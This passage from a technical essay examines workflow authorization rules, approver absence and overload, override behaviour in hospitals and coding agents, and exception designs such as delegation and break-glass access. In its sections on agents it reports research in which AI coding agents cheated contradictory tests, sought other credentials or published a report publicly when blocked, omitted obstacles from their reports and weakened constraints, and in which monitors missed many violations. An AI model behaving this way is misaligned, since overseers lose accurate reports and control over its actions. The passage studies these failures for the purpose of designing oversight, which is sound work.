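This makes the release statically resilient to one absence. It is also decrementally resilient, but only if the monitor assigns steps carefully. Suppose h2 makes the request and b1 then fails. Agent b2 must review the code, so only h2 is left to review security, but the rules forbid this because h2 made the request. To allow for absence, the monitor should assign the request to h1 or h3, and have an agent review security whenever one can.

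The release is not dynamically resilient, even to one absence at a time. Suppose h1 makes the request and b1 reviews the code. Agent b2 is down when the security review is due, so h2 does it. By the time the release needs approval, b2 is back but h3 is away, and neither h1 nor h2 may approve. A third agent on model B that can do both reviews would solve this, as would a fourth human who can request and approve. But the game is stricter than real work because the first player can never wait. A real team could approve the release when h3 returned.

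### How hard resiliency is to check

Crampton and colleagues point out that a program can test static resiliency by removing each possible set of t participants and checking whether the rest have a valid assignment. The enlarged release has eight participants, so testing for one absence takes eight checks and testing for two takes 28. The release is blocked when any of 13 of those 28 pairs is absent: any two humans, any two agents on model A, both agents on model B, or a human and an agent on model B. Testing for five absences among 100 participants would take about 75 million checks.

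Fong (2018), in *Results in Workflow Resiliency*, proved that static resiliency is Π₂ᵖ-complete, settling a question that Wang and Li had left open. Solving a problem in this class means determining whether every choice of one kind allows a suitable choice of another, in this case whether every set of absentees leaves a valid assignment. Fong concludes that a SAT solver is unlikely to be enough and shows how to use answer set programming, a form of logic programming that can express such nested conditions. Wang and Li proved that decremental and dynamic resiliency are PSPACE-complete, a level of difficulty typical of games in which two players alternate for many rounds. Computer scientists believe that PSPACE-complete problems are harder than Π₂ᵖ-complete ones.

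Fong also defines one-shot resiliency, in which the opponent may permanently remove up to t participants, but only once, at any point in the task. It falls between static and decremental resiliency in both strictness and difficulty. One-shot resiliency reasonably describes a model outage, which removes several agents at once.

*The Bi-Objective Workflow Satisfiability Problem and Workflow Resiliency* claims that, for user-independent rules, all three checks are fixed-parameter tractable in k + t, the number of steps plus the number of absences. The proof has a gap because it replaces the games with a requirement that every sequence of absences leave some valid assignment that avoids those absences, so the planner in effect knows who will leave later. Two steps that the same person must do pass this test, because the planner can pick someone who stays, but they fail Wang and Li's game.

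A different argument still proves the result. Since participants with identical authorizations are interchangeable, a program can keep k + t of each kind, discard the rest and solve the game for those that remain. There are at most 2^k kinds, so the size of this smaller game depends only on k and t.

Fong objects that t is often not small. If an organisation wants to be able to keep working with 5% of its staff absent, t grows with the workforce. This matters little for a team of eight, where a program can solve the game by working backwards from the end of the task. Erre, a tool Zavatteri and Viganò present in *Last man standing* (2019), automates the check for all three levels. If the workflow is resilient, Erre also produces a strategy for assigning the steps as absences occur.

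### The chance that a task finishes

A yes or no treats a likely absence and an unlikely one alike. Suppose that each human is absent 10% of the time, independently of the others, that absences last for the whole task, and that agents are always available. The release with b2 but without h3 needs both humans, so it can finish with probability 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81. Adding h3 means that any two of three humans are enough, and the probability becomes

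0.9³ + 3 × 0.9² × 0.1 = 0.972.

The share of blocked releases falls from 19% to 2.8%, or from 190 in 1,000 to 28.

The repair that keeps a human security review, which adds h3 but not b2, handles absences much worse. Every release then needs all three humans, so absences block 27.1% of releases. An organisation that wants more human checks therefore also needs spare humans. A fourth human who could do all three human jobs would reduce the share of blocked releases to 5.2%.

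The third human helps only if the system can choose people according to who is present. If it names h1 and h2 in advance and never reassigns their steps, the chance of finishing is still 81%. The bi-objective paper's method for choosing an assignment in advance rules out people whose calendars show they will be away, then minimises the sum of the remaining probabilities of absence over all steps. One minus that sum is a lower bound on the chance of finishing. In the paper's purchasing example, the best valid assignment has a bound of 86%. Giving up a safeguard by allowing one broken constraint raises the bound only to 90%.

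*Quantitative Workflow Resiliency* (Mace, Morisset and van Moorsel, 2014) calculates the chance of finishing a workflow when the system can respond to absences during the task. It uses a Markov decision process, a model in which each choice leads to the next state with known probabilities. A state records the current step, who did the earlier steps and who is absent. Finishing earns a reward of 1, stopping early earns 0, and breaking a rule carries an infinite penalty. The highest expected reward is the best achievable chance of finishing within the rules.

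Mace and colleagues tested four ways of assigning participants in a workflow with ten steps, six people and 12 separation and binding rules. At most one person left during each run.

| Who gets the next step | Tasks finished | Average steps completed |
|---|---|---|
| Anyone the rules allow at that point | 13.6% | 5.20 |
| Anyone who leaves a valid assignment if nobody else goes absent | 76.9% | 8.83 |
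| Whoever gives the best chance of finishing | 80.3% | 8.67 |
| Whoever gives the most completed steps on average | 79.3% | 9.29 |

Most of the improvement came from looking ahead at the rules, and planning for absence added only 3.4 percentage points. Planning for absence helped more in a three-step workflow with up to two absences, where it raised the share of tasks finished from 26% to 43%.

These percentages don't predict results for a normal working week, because the tests gave equal weight to 61 attendance patterns and everybody was present in only one. The bi-objective paper criticises this assumption, since a full team is usually far more likely than any particular absence. An organisation can weight the patterns using its own attendance records instead. *WRAD*, by Mace, Morisset and van Moorsel, describes a tool for analysing resiliency while a workflow is still being designed.

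### Absences that happen together

Holidays, office closures and flu outbreaks make people absent at the same time. In the table, each human is still absent 10% of the time, but the overlap varies. The third column assumes the organisation has added both b2 and h3.

| Pattern of absence | Blocked with two humans | Blocked with three humans |
|---|---|---|
| Never two people at once | 20.0% | 0% |
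| Independent | 19.0% | 2.8% |
| Everyone away 5% of the time, otherwise independent | 14.7% | 5.8% |
| Always everyone at once | 10.0% | 10.0% |

When approvers' absences overlap, a team that needs every approver is blocked on fewer days, but a team with a spare is blocked on more because the spare tends to be away when the others are. With three human approvers, a shared closure 5% of the time roughly doubles the share of releases blocked. The organisation can reduce this by staggering planned leave, which costs less than hiring a fourth approver.

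The main shared cause of absence among agents is the model they run on. An outage of model A removes a1, a2 and a3, so nobody can write or deploy. An outage of model B removes b1 and b2, so nobody can review the code under the different-model rule. The release can therefore go ahead without any one agent, but not during an outage of either model. If each model is down 1% of the time, independently, the share of blocked releases rises from 2.8% to 4.7%, and adding more copies of the same agents would not reduce it. An agent on a third model could take over code review during an outage of model B, but h2 would then have to review security, so all three humans would need to be present.

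### When approvers are present but overloaded

A rule can also fail because people have more to approve than they have time for. Suppose h1 makes all the requests and h2 is the only approver, taking 20 minutes on average. If λ releases arrive per hour and h2 can handle μ = 3, h2 is busy for a fraction ρ = λ/μ of the time. With random arrivals and variable approval times, standard queueing theory gives an average wait before approval starts of

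W = ρ / (μ − λ) hours.

The table compares this with a team in which h3 also approves.

| Releases per hour | Average wait with h2 alone | Average wait with h2 and h3 |
|---|---|---|
| 2.0 | 40 minutes | 2.5 minutes |
| 2.7 | 3 hours | 5 minutes |
| 4.0 | Grows without limit | 16 minutes |
| 5.4 | Grows without limit | 85 minutes |

Waits become long well before approvers reach full capacity. Increasing releases from 2 to 2.7 an hour, or by 35%, makes the wait for h2 four and a half times as long.

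Absence and overload also make each other worse. At four releases an hour, h2 and h3 can keep up. If h3 is away, every release still has a valid assignment, but the backlog grows by one release an hour. With three humans who are each absent 10% of the time, exactly one is absent 24.3% of the time. In the earlier figure of 2.8%, all of those periods count as successes, although a busy team might fall behind in many of them.

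Releases sent back for changes add to the load when they return for review. *Queue & AI* (2026) models failed AI-assisted tasks as rejoining the queue they came from. If h2 receives 2.4 new releases an hour and sends back a fifth of all the releases it reviews, it has 2.4 / 0.8 = 3 to review each hour, which is all it can handle. Code written by agents may need more rounds of review. *Human-AI Synergy in Agentic Code Review* (2026) examined 278,790 review conversations in 300 open-source projects. According to *Who Pays the Review Cost?* (2026), human reviewers went through 11.8% more rounds for AI-generated code than for human-written code. If every round took equally long, that increase would push an approver handling 2.7 releases an hour just past capacity.

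The best evidence on volume comes from *AI Writes Faster Than Humans Can Review* (He, Agarwal and colleagues, 2026), which followed 802 developers at a software company from January 2024 to April 2026. In June 2025, the company's chief technology officer set a goal of doubling merged pull requests per engineer. By the end of the study, the company labelled about 90% of pull requests as AI-authored, and both output per developer and the number of pull requests each reviewer handled had roughly doubled. Automated review soon covered more pull requests than human review did, and human reviewers increasingly approved changes without comment.

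The queue formula assumes that the average approval time stays constant, but these reviewers seem to have coped partly by doing less on each pull request. An approval rule with overloaded reviewers may therefore provide less and less protection without causing visible delays. He and colleagues found no rise in reverted changes or later fixes, so the lighter reviews did not cause obvious harm. But people revert changes only when they notice a problem, and automated review may have caught some of what humans missed. The company was also an unusually favourable case, with no limits on spending for AI tools.

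Sending more decisions to a tired reviewer can reduce safety. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) models reviewers whose attention declines with each request and finds that the safest policy sends them only some actions. Suppose an approver has four hours a day for 12 risky releases and 36 routine ones, and the risky ones contain three quarters of the dangerous changes. If the approver spends 20 minutes on each risky release and catches 90% of its dangerous changes, that stops 67.5% of all dangerous changes. Reviewing all 48 releases would leave five minutes for each, and would stop more dangerous changes only if the approver caught over 67.5% of them at that speed.

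### Setting a limit on review

An organisation should therefore decide how many approvals it can staff before it requires them. Reid and colleagues recommend that the system slow the agents down, pause low-priority ones or bring in more reviewers when requests exceed a reviewer's limit. They also suggest tracking how long requests wait and how long reviewers spend on them. Both measures are necessary because a short queue may mean that there are enough reviewers or that reviewers are approving requests without reading them.

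Some approvals are useless if they come too late. *SARC* compares the expected wait with the time in which someone can still easily undo an action. If no human can respond within that time, the system must refuse the action. Refusing is safe when nothing happens until a human agrees, as in the release, but when there are too few approvers, the approval rule effectively bans the actions it covers.

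A fixed limit protects reviewers but cannot keep up with growing demand. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026), a proposal for rationing human review of AI output, proves that if demand grows at a steady rate and review capacity does not, the backlog stays bounded only if the share of requests admitted falls towards zero. If agents' requests doubled every year, the share humans could review would halve every year. A separate route for urgent requests doesn't avoid this, because the people who check whether a request qualifies can also fall behind.

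## What people and agents do when rules block the work

When an approver is away or overloaded, whoever needs the approval can wait, give up, report the problem or bypass the rule. People probably bypass rules that block their work, and organisations probably weaken those rules eventually. Most of the evidence comes from hospitals, which have logged overrides for about twenty years, and from coding agents, whose users answer permission prompts throughout the day.

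People work around rules for at least three reasons, and each needs a different remedy. Sometimes the rules leave no permitted way to do the task, as the seven release rules do together. Sometimes the permitted way takes too long, such as when it requires a three-hour wait for h2's approval. And sometimes people have to approve things that need no decision, as would happen if h1 had to confirm every file an agent opened.

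### Hospital staff without a permitted route

Hospitals limit who may open a patient's record, usually by role and department. But patients move between departments and their treatment changes, so Norwegian record systems let staff authorize themselves to open a record that the rules would otherwise block. They choose a reason from a list, and the system logs it. A separate function exists for emergencies.

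Rostad and Edsberg (2006), in *A Study of Access Control Requirements for Healthcare Systems*, examined the access logs of a hospital system that relied heavily on such exceptions. They concluded that staff used them too often and too widely for them to count as exceptions. Hystad (2014), in *Tilgangsstyring av elektronisk pasientjournal*, a Norwegian master's thesis, reports Rostad's later figures for eight hospitals. In one month, staff authorized themselves 54,096 times, or 17% of all record openings, and used the emergency function 67 times. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites another Norwegian count, in which about 45% of users had authorized themselves and opened about half of 100,000 patient records that way. The share of records is higher than the 17% of openings because a record counts if it was opened this way even once.

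Hystad also obtained two months of logs from Sørlandet Hospital, a public hospital trust in southern Norway, for August and September 2013.

| Reason staff chose | Exceptions | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Internal checks and quality assurance | 10,031 | 29.9% |
| Enquiry from someone treating the patient | 6,733 | 20.1% |
| Follow-up work | 4,844 | 14.4% |
| Documents for public bodies, lawyers or insurers | 4,375 | 13.0% |
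| Enquiry from the patient | 3,091 | 9.2% |
| Emergency | 180 | 0.5% |
| All other reasons | 4,323 | 12.9% |

Most of these are routine duties that the rules would have made impossible without the exception, because the staff's ordinary access did not cover the records they needed. The individual shares are less reliable than the total, because staff can pick the wrong reason. In an earlier study at Rikshospitalet in Oslo, a third of the heaviest users of exceptions did not choose their reason deliberately.

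The same trust provides the clearest case of an organisation weakening a rule because people could not work with it. In 2012 it introduced a system that grants access based on decisions about a patient's treatment. The software could not follow the course of treatment for all staff, and staff complained that using so many exceptions was cumbersome. According to Hystad, the trust therefore gave them wider access than it had originally wanted. This is one trust's account of its own project, but it explains why the rule changed, which a log of overrides cannot show.

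Better lists of reasons did not solve the problem. Rostad had proposed six new standard reasons for self-authorization, and the software at Sørlandet already included equivalents of four of them. Staff there still used exceptions more than 16,000 times a month, because adding a reason labels an override but doesn't remove the need for it. Rostad's doctoral thesis, *Access Control in Healthcare Information Systems* (2009), concludes that access rules should follow the process of care.

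People elsewhere probably override rules less readily than hospital staff do. Most safety-critical systems refuse access when authorization is uncertain, but hospital systems allow it, because a clinician who cannot see a record may harm a patient. A late software release rarely creates that much pressure to override a rule.

### Slow rules and needless prompts

When the permitted route takes too long, people may bypass it, as nurses sometimes do with drug cabinets on hospital wards. A pharmacist normally checks a prescription before the cabinet releases the medicine, and nurses can override this check when the need is urgent. According to *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use of automated dispensing*, a review of research on these cabinets, nurses also override it when nothing is urgent. One study in the review notes that queues at the cabinet can lead to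 more overrides. Prescribing in good time would shorten the wait without changing the rule, and another study suggests it would prevent some overrides.

Alerts that interrupt clinicians as they work are the clearest examples of needless prompts. *A Systematic Approach to Screen, Identify, and Correct Malfunctioning Interruptive Alerts* describes one that reminds staff to verify the medicines a patient was taking before admission, but also fires by accident when an outpatient clinician opens the record. Clinicians can only dismiss such an alert, and dismissing it doesn't help them judge the next one.

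Clinicians sometimes override an alert because it reaches them before they are ready to act on it, not because they reject its advice. In *User Actions within a Clinical Decision Support Alert*, clinicians overrode 59.6% of 1,243 alerts about high blood pressure in patients with kidney disease. Their most common reasons were that they would first measure the blood pressure again, review the patient's chart or talk to the patient.

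Some overrides are dangerous, however. *Are We Heeding the Warning Signs?* examined 496 cases in which primary care providers overrode a warning that two drugs might interact. The researchers judged 158 of these overrides (32%) inappropriate, many because the combination could cause a sharp fall in blood pressure, serotonin syndrome or heart damage. By that judgment, providers were right to override about two thirds of the warnings, but switching the alerts off would have removed a warning that mattered in the rest.

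In 2008 Adam Beautement, Angela Sasse and Mike Wonham argued that employees have a "compliance budget", a limited amount of effort they will put into security before they start to work around it. If they are right, needless prompts use up effort that employees would otherwise put into the important ones.

### How people answer agents' permission prompts

Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user by default before running a command or changing a file. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* reports that users accepted 93% of these prompts. The company's later article, *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026), gives 97%.

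Many users also keep the prompts from appearing. By June 2026, 49.5% of active users of the command-line version had written a rule that approves certain commands automatically, and many of these rules approved almost any command. In all, 62% had at some point turned the prompts off or told the agent to stop asking about commands. A quarter of interactive sessions began with the prompts off, a setting similar to Codex's Full Access mode.

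Experienced users let agents run on automatic approval more often than new users do. In Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), users with fewer than 50 sessions let the agent run without any manual approval in about 20% of sessions, compared with over 40% among users who had reached 750 sessions. Part of the difference may arise because people who dislike handing over control stop using the agent before they reach 750 sessions.

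Experienced users still supervised the agent, interrupting it in about 9% of its turns, compared with 5% for newer users. Anthropic interprets this as a shift from approving each action in advance to watching and stepping in. But users most often interrupted to supply missing technical information or correct the agent (32%), or because it was slow or doing too much (17%). Users who interrupt for these reasons may be watching the quality of the work more than its safety.

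Most commands are harmless and deserve approval, so a 97% approval rate does not prove that people are careless. To find out what users do with a harmful command, Anthropic commissioned a study of 1,053 paid testers. Partway through a coding session, the text of one prompt changed to show a clearly dangerous command, which would not actually run. Of the testers, 143 (13.6%) refused it. The refusal rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts.

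The drop fits the idea that repeated prompts wear people down, although testers who got through 50 prompts may have been the ones who always clicked fastest. The testers were working in a test environment instead of on their own projects, so they had less reason to be careful. Even so, a check that stops one dangerous command in seven gives little protection.

The study also supports Anthropic's decision to make "auto mode" the default for new sessions on its individual and team plans from 14 August 2026. Auto mode sends each action to a classifier, a separate model that blocks risky ones, and it stopped 89% of the same dangerous commands. In an earlier test on 52 real cases in which an agent had overstepped its instructions, the classifier missed 17%. In most of the missed cases, it detected the danger but wrongly treated something the user had said earlier as consent. Anthropic still advises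 people to review high-stakes changes to production systems themselves.

Evidence from real use is consistent with this but weaker. Among sessions that Anthropic's safety systems had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action the user had not explicitly requested, compared with 2.4% of those in auto mode. Users chose their own mode, so the two groups may have been doing different work.

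### What agents do with an impossible task

For *ImpossibleBench*, Zhong, Raghunathan and Carlini (2025) took tasks from two existing collections, one of short programming exercises and one of repairs to real software projects. They altered the automated tests to contradict the written specification, so a coding agent could pass only by violating the specification. They told the agents to follow the specification, and to stop and explain if the tests were wrong.

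On the repair tasks with contradictory tests, GPT-5 cheated to pass the tests 54% of the time, Claude Opus 4.1 50% and OpenAI's o3 49%. GPT-5's rate was 76% in a version of the repair tasks where one test expected a wrong answer, but only 2.9% on the matching version of the short exercises. Some agents disobeyed an explicit prohibition, while others followed its wording but defeated its purpose.

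Clearer instructions helped, but less on the realistic repair tasks. On the short exercises with contradictory tests, telling GPT-5 to stop and explain any inconsistency reduced how often it broke the specification from 92% to 1%, although o3 still did so 33% of the time. On the repair tasks, strict instructions lowered the rate only from 66% to 54% for GPT-5 and from 55% to 50% for Claude Opus 4.1.

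Giving agents an official way to stop made more difference for OpenAI's models. An agent that found an error in the task could ask for a human, which ended the attempt at once. GPT-5's rate fell from 54% to 9% and o3's from 49% to 12%. Claude Opus 4.1 improved much less. The option slightly lowered performance on possible tasks, but Zhong and colleagues still recommend it. Letting agents submit again after a failed attempt raised the average rate across all the models from 33% to 38%. An organisation should therefore avoid a system that simply returns a blocked task to the agent with an instruction to try again.

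These are 2025 models, and their successors may behave differently. The figures also do not measure how often the agents reported the conflict. An agent that followed the specification might have explained the problem or just failed the tests.

Agents also overstep when an obstacle interrupts real work. Anthropic's internal examples include an agent that hit an access error and searched for other credentials without asking, and one that could not save a report to an internal drive and tried to publish it on a public site. Anthropic calls this behaviour overeager because the agent is trying to finish what the user asked for. These obstacles are not always rules, but an agent that treats every refusal as a technical fault will respond to a safety rule the same way.

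A test that only counts broken rules would give a perfect score to an agent that refused every task. *EmbodiedGovBench* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), a proposed benchmark for robots, is designed to avoid this by also scoring whether the system asks for review at the right times and recovers from failures. In its worked example, a kitchen robot has to fetch a mug that it cannot see. It can open a cabinet and look inside, but needs a supervisor's approval to do so. One system opens the cabinet without approval, while another asks, gets approval and then opens it.

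Both systems complete the task, so an ordinary benchmark would rate them equally. The first scores 0.58 on respect for the limits of its authority, and the second scores 1.00. These numbers illustrate the scoring and are not experimental results. If no approval came, the robot could still look from another angle or report that it had not found the mug. The supervisor in the example answers in 1.2 seconds, which makes asking for permission look quick. A case where an agent waits three hours for h2 would better show how systems behave when permission is slow to arrive.

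### Obstacles that nobody reports

An agent can obey every rule and still leave a conflict out of its report. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) found that these two models took fewer improper actions than their predecessor, GPT-6 Astra, in simulated workplace tasks. But in two other tests, they more often failed to mention obstacles that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduced these omissions.

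Leaving an obstacle out of a report can do more lasting harm than breaking a single rule. Suppose an agent coordinates the release under all seven rules and finds that nobody may do the security review. If it reports the conflict, the teams can extract the conflict set and choose a repair. If it marks the release as ready without mentioning the missing review, the team that wrote the last rule will believe the rule works, and the same conflict will recur at the next release. Passing the work between several agents adds to the risk. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* found that agents tend to weaken constraints as they pass them on.

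Monitoring recovers only some of this information. When Zhong and colleagues had language models search the agents' records for violations of the specifications, the monitors caught 86–89% of them on the short exercises but 42–65% on the repair tasks. An obstacle that an agent met but never mentioned may be harder to detect than a violation, which is an action, since the record might show only that the agent did something else.

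In ordinary use, agents stop and ask. Anthropic found that Claude Code asked for clarification more than twice as often on the most complex tasks as on the simplest. Of its stops, 12% were to request missing credentials or access, and 11% were to get approval or confirmation. These figures cover only the obstacles that the agent raised, so they don't measure the share it did not report.

People leave poor records too. In *Retrospective descriptive assessment of clinical decision support medication-related alerts*, a study of two Saudi hospitals, staff gave no reason for 37.7% of the drug alerts they overrode. For another 43.3% they chose "physician approved override", which records who agreed but not why. Some typed their own explanation, but 68% of those entries were meaningless characters. The hospitals therefore learned very little about which alerts were wrong, despite asking for reasons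 millions of times.

Staff may also avoid drawing attention to an override. The rules at Sørlandet allowed users to authorize themselves, but users told Hystad that doing so felt illegal and made them feel the hospital distrusted them. People who feel that way are unlikely to report that a rule doesn't work.

### When friction is the purpose

Some rules are meant to block work. If the second signatory refuses to sign a cheque, the payment stops, and the rule has worked. On this view, the number of people a rule blocks or annoys is little evidence of whether it is worth keeping.

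Evidence from the Norwegian hospitals gives this some support. The emergency function typically required users to re-enter their password and state a reason, and it opened only part of the record for a limited time. In one month, staff used it 67 times and the easier exception 54,096 times. The extra effort may have discouraged misuse, but few people needed the emergency function anyway because they could use the easier exception.

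Patients' privacy does need protection from staff. In surveys that Hystad cites, between 13.6% and 17.6% of users admitted reading confidential information without a professional reason. Logging is meant to deter this, but it also deters legitimate reading. In one survey, 5.1% of respondents said that logging had at least once kept them from reading something they should have read. In another, 14.7% agreed at least slightly that it had.

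People also use their judgement when they are asked about something that matters. Claude Code's users reject only 3% of requests to carry out individual actions, but 39% of the plans it presents for approval. Many of those rejections are probably about design choices rather than safety, but they show that users will stop and read when asked about the direction of the work. An organisation could ask h1 to approve only the plan for a release and the final deployment, not the dozens of commands in between.

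Deterrence makes the value of friction hard to measure. A log can record every override and every hour of delay, but not the frauds that nobody attempted because they would have needed an accomplice. A manager who judges rules by their logs alone will therefore tend to weaken the ones that deter best.

### Telling the causes apart

None of these studies randomly assigned people to workable or unworkable rules. Hospitals with many exceptions may differ from other hospitals in staffing, software or training, and users who turn off prompts may have more routine work. *ImpossibleBench* changed one condition at a time, so it shows that an official way out reduced rule-breaking by two models. But it did not measure how often the same agents took shortcuts on possible tasks, so it does not show how much of the rule-breaking happened because the tasks were impossible.

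An organisation can learn more about its own rules, because each cause should leave a different pattern.

| Cause | Expected pattern | How to check |
|---|---|---|
| Impossible rule | Every completed task of that kind involves an override or a breach | Look for a valid assignment |
| Slow rule | Overrides increase when approvers are away or the queue is long | Compare overrides with waiting times |
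| Needless prompt | People approve almost every request within seconds, even when they are not busy | Have someone with time to spare judge a sample of requests |

An analyst can run only the first of these checks before anyone has tried the task, because the others need evidence about behaviour. The last is the easiest to get wrong, because people approve everything within seconds both when a prompt is unnecessary and when it matters but they have stopped reading it. Planting known bad requests, as Reid and colleagues suggest for approval queues, would distinguish the two cases. If approvers let the bad requests through, the prompt isn't protecting anything yet, though it may still be worth having.

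The organisation should count overrides separately for each kind of task. Under all seven rules, routine releases that skip the security review can go ahead, but sensitive ones cannot. If one release in ten is sensitive, the log would show overrides in only 10% of releases, which looks like a reasonable rate for exceptions even though no sensitive release had followed the rules.

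## Designing exceptions that do not become routine

Suppose attackers are exploiting a flaw in released software, and the fix is ready except for approval from h1, who is on a long flight. Few organisations would leave the flaw open until h1 lands. They could let a colleague approve the fix with h1's authority, override the approval rule and review the decision later, accept another safeguard in place of the approval, or take the software offline. The right choice depends on why the fix is blocked, and any of the first three can become routine.

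### Delegation

Delegation lets one participant temporarily use another's authority. *Delegation and Satisfiability in Workflow Systems* (Crampton and Khambhammettu, 2008) distinguishes a grant, after which both participants may do the step, from a transfer, after which only the recipient may. A grant only adds a name to the list of participants authorized for the step, so every valid assignment stays valid. A transfer also removes a name, so it can leave the workflow with no valid assignment of participants to steps.

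A transfer can block a running task even if new tasks can still finish. Suppose the release has its first six rules, and a2's operator transfers a2's authority to deploy to a1 because a2's deployment credentials need replacing. New releases can still be completed if a2 writes the code and a1 deploys it. But if a1 has already written the code for a release in progress, nobody can deploy it. Crampton and Khambhammettu would therefore allow a transfer only if new tasks and all running ones can still be completed. Ending a delegation also takes authority away from an agent, so the system should run the same check then.

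Delegation can also defeat a separation rule. *On the Security of Delegation in Access Control Systems* (Wang, Li and Chen, 2008) describes a company where one treasurer must prepare each cheque and another must approve it. A treasurer who is ill may transfer the role to a clerk. Alice, a treasurer, transfers her role to Bob, a clerk, who prepares a cheque. She then takes the role back and approves the cheque. The log shows two different people, each a treasurer at the time, although both used the same treasurer's role.

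The release repaired with b2, the second agent on model B, has the same weakness. If h1 lends approval rights to a new colleague, h3, h1 can request a release and h3 can approve it without h2 taking part. The system can prevent this by applying each separation rule to the lender as well as the borrower.

Wang and colleagues call delegation secure if it never lets a group complete a task that the same group could not complete without it. If the group is the whole organisation, secure delegation cannot make a workflow possible to complete when no valid assignment exists. It can help when someone is absent, provided that person arranged it before leaving. To remove that condition, Crampton and Morisset proposed a system that delegates automatically when no authorised participant is present, according to a survey by dos Santos and Ranise. The survey also describes Khan and Fong's work on "feasibility",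 meaning whether the permitted changes to authorisations can ever produce a satisfiable workflow. An organisation could test for feasibility in advance to find out which absences its delegation rules cover.

### Break-glass access

Break-glass access, named after fire alarms, lets someone bypass normal controls in an emergency. *Design for Least Privilege*, by Barrett, Joyner and colleagues, describes how Google engineers approach it. In general, only the team responsible for keeping a service running should be able to use it. They should test it regularly and monitor every use. For one type of network control, it should work only from specific rooms with extra physical security.

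Google's *Binary Authorization for Borg* describes how Borg, the system that runs Google's services, normally blocks software that does not meet its service's policy. By default, the policy requires code to have gone through the usual submission process, including review. In an emergency, a developer can bypass the block by setting a flag and giving a justification. Borg logs the bypass with a reference to a snapshot of the code, and notifies the central security team and the team that owns the service. A check that runs at least once a day finds software deployed this way and alerts the owners.

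Google describes an alert, not an automatic shutdown, so the unreviewed code can keep running until its owners act. Making the override expire automatically would be stricter but could bring back the outage that justified it. A compromise is to have a manager decide whether the code keeps running if nobody has reviewed it within a day.

The scope of the access matters as much as its duration. Barrett and colleagues warn that logging the start of an unrestricted session reveals little about what someone did in it. Overriding one rule for one release is easier to review. Google Cloud's *Deploy only what you trust* describes this narrower kind of override for customers, who can flag a single deployment to let it violate policy. The flag stays in the audit log.

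Google typically leaves the review of emergency access to the team that used it. A team might review the past week's uses at its weekly meeting, where colleagues can recognise any that were suspicious or unnecessary. A central group looks for security breaches across teams. Barrett and colleagues caution that without a culture of careful auditing, reviews can become a formality and emergency access can become routine. They say that when a task keeps requiring emergency access, the organisation often needs to provide a safer normal way to do it.

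Exceptions can also require a second person's agreement beforehand. Google Cloud's *Authentication and authorization guidelines* recommend that two administrators approve sensitive actions. This works only if the second person can refuse, which is hard when the requester is a manager or is standing at the approver's desk. Barrett and colleagues suggest letting approvers refer a case to a security team afterwards, or having someone independent audit a share of approvals.

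Authorizing an override is also a step, and the rules can make it impossible too. Suppose only a human who took no other part in a release may authorize an override. Both h1 and h2 take part in every release, so nobody qualifies. The organisation could bring in h3 to authorize overrides, but if it let h3 request and approve releases instead, the seven rules would have a valid assignment and no override would be necessary.

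### Compensating controls for small teams

Ana and Ben's original policy required three people for every change. Emergency access doesn't suit that policy because they are short of a person every day. An alternative is a compensating control, which is a different safeguard against the same risk. The Green Book, the US Government Accountability Office's internal control standards, tells managers to design alternative controls when limited staff make it impractical to separate duties. In its 2006 guidance for smaller public companies, COSO, the committee behind the main American framework for internal control, suggests that managers review transaction reports, check selected transactions against supporting documents, count assets periodically and check reconciliations. These measures mostly detect problems afterwards instead of preventing them.

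Large organisations also use compensating controls. Google says human review before deployment is a poor fit for some work, such as developing machine learning code iteratively, and that it uses alternative controls there, though it does not describe them. A service can also have a more permissive policy if it handles no sensitive data or, in rare cases, has an approved exception. Policy changes require review, like any other code change.

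One workable arrangement is for Ana to write and release while Ben reviews. The release system could accept only the exact version Ben reviewed. It could install that version on a few servers first, check that they work and then continue gradually, as Barrett and colleagues recommend for configuration changes. Someone outside the team could inspect a sample of releases each month. This arrangement limits the damage from mistakes, but it protects less against fraud than the original policy, because fraud would require two people to collude instead of three.

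Compensating controls can fail without anyone noticing. The outside inspector may stop looking or rely on a log that Ana can edit. The arrangement may also continue after the team hires a third person. The arrangement should therefore have a named owner and proof that someone is carrying it out, and it should end on a set date unless the owner renews it.

### Stopping by default

The remaining option is to stop the task until someone resolves the problem. In August 2026, OpenAI adopted such a default for its most advanced training. According to Fortune's *OpenAI says it paused AI training for two weeks* (2026), automated monitors are designed to alert staff within 30 minutes of detecting worrying activity. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false, they must pause the run. Worrying activity could therefore continue for an hour, but staff can stop it without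 proving that it is dangerous.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, published in November 2026, describes faster ways to stop work. If monitoring detects that a model in training has reached the internet, the work stops automatically. Staff can also order a research job to halt, which stops the model's output within 35 seconds.

A stop also needs a condition for restarting. Help Net Security's *OpenAI puts major frontier AI training run on hold over cyber risks* reports that many workloads were to stay paused until staff had moved them to upgraded environments, with priority for safety and alignment work. This condition is better than a fixed date because it is tied to the fault that caused the pause.

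These stops prevent breaches but do not resolve conflicts between rules, so if all seven rules block a release today, they will block it again tomorrow. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training* shows how to avoid setting an impossible rule. It says developers should have to produce structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run. Ideally this would be a full safety case, an evidence-based argument of the kind used in other safety-critical industries. OpenAI treats that as a goal for now because it is hard to make such a case as rigorous for AI models as for aviation or nuclear power. If it had required full safety cases immediately, it might have had to stop every run or keep waiving the rule.

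Stopping is safe only if nothing harmful continues in the meantime. In the example of the exploited flaw, blocking the fix leaves customers exposed, so the safe default is to take the software offline.

The table gives terms an organisation could adopt for each kind of exception.

| Exception | Who may invoke it | What to record | When it ends | How it fails |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Delegation | The absent approver, or the system using a deputy named in advance | Lender, borrower and release | When that release ends | One person's authority counts twice |
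| Break-glass access | A few on-call humans | Rule broken, reason, exact version deployed | When someone completes the missing check | It becomes the normal route |
| Compensating control | The rule's owner, in advance | Rule replaced, risk covered, proof that the substitute is working | When the team can meet the rule, or after a year unless renewed | Nobody carries it out |
| Stop | Any participant, including an agent | Cause, and condition for restarting | When that condition is met | Harm continues while the task waits, or people bypass the stop |

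When a team can never meet a rule, only compensating controls address the problem. Break-glass access allows one release, but the next will run into the same conflict.

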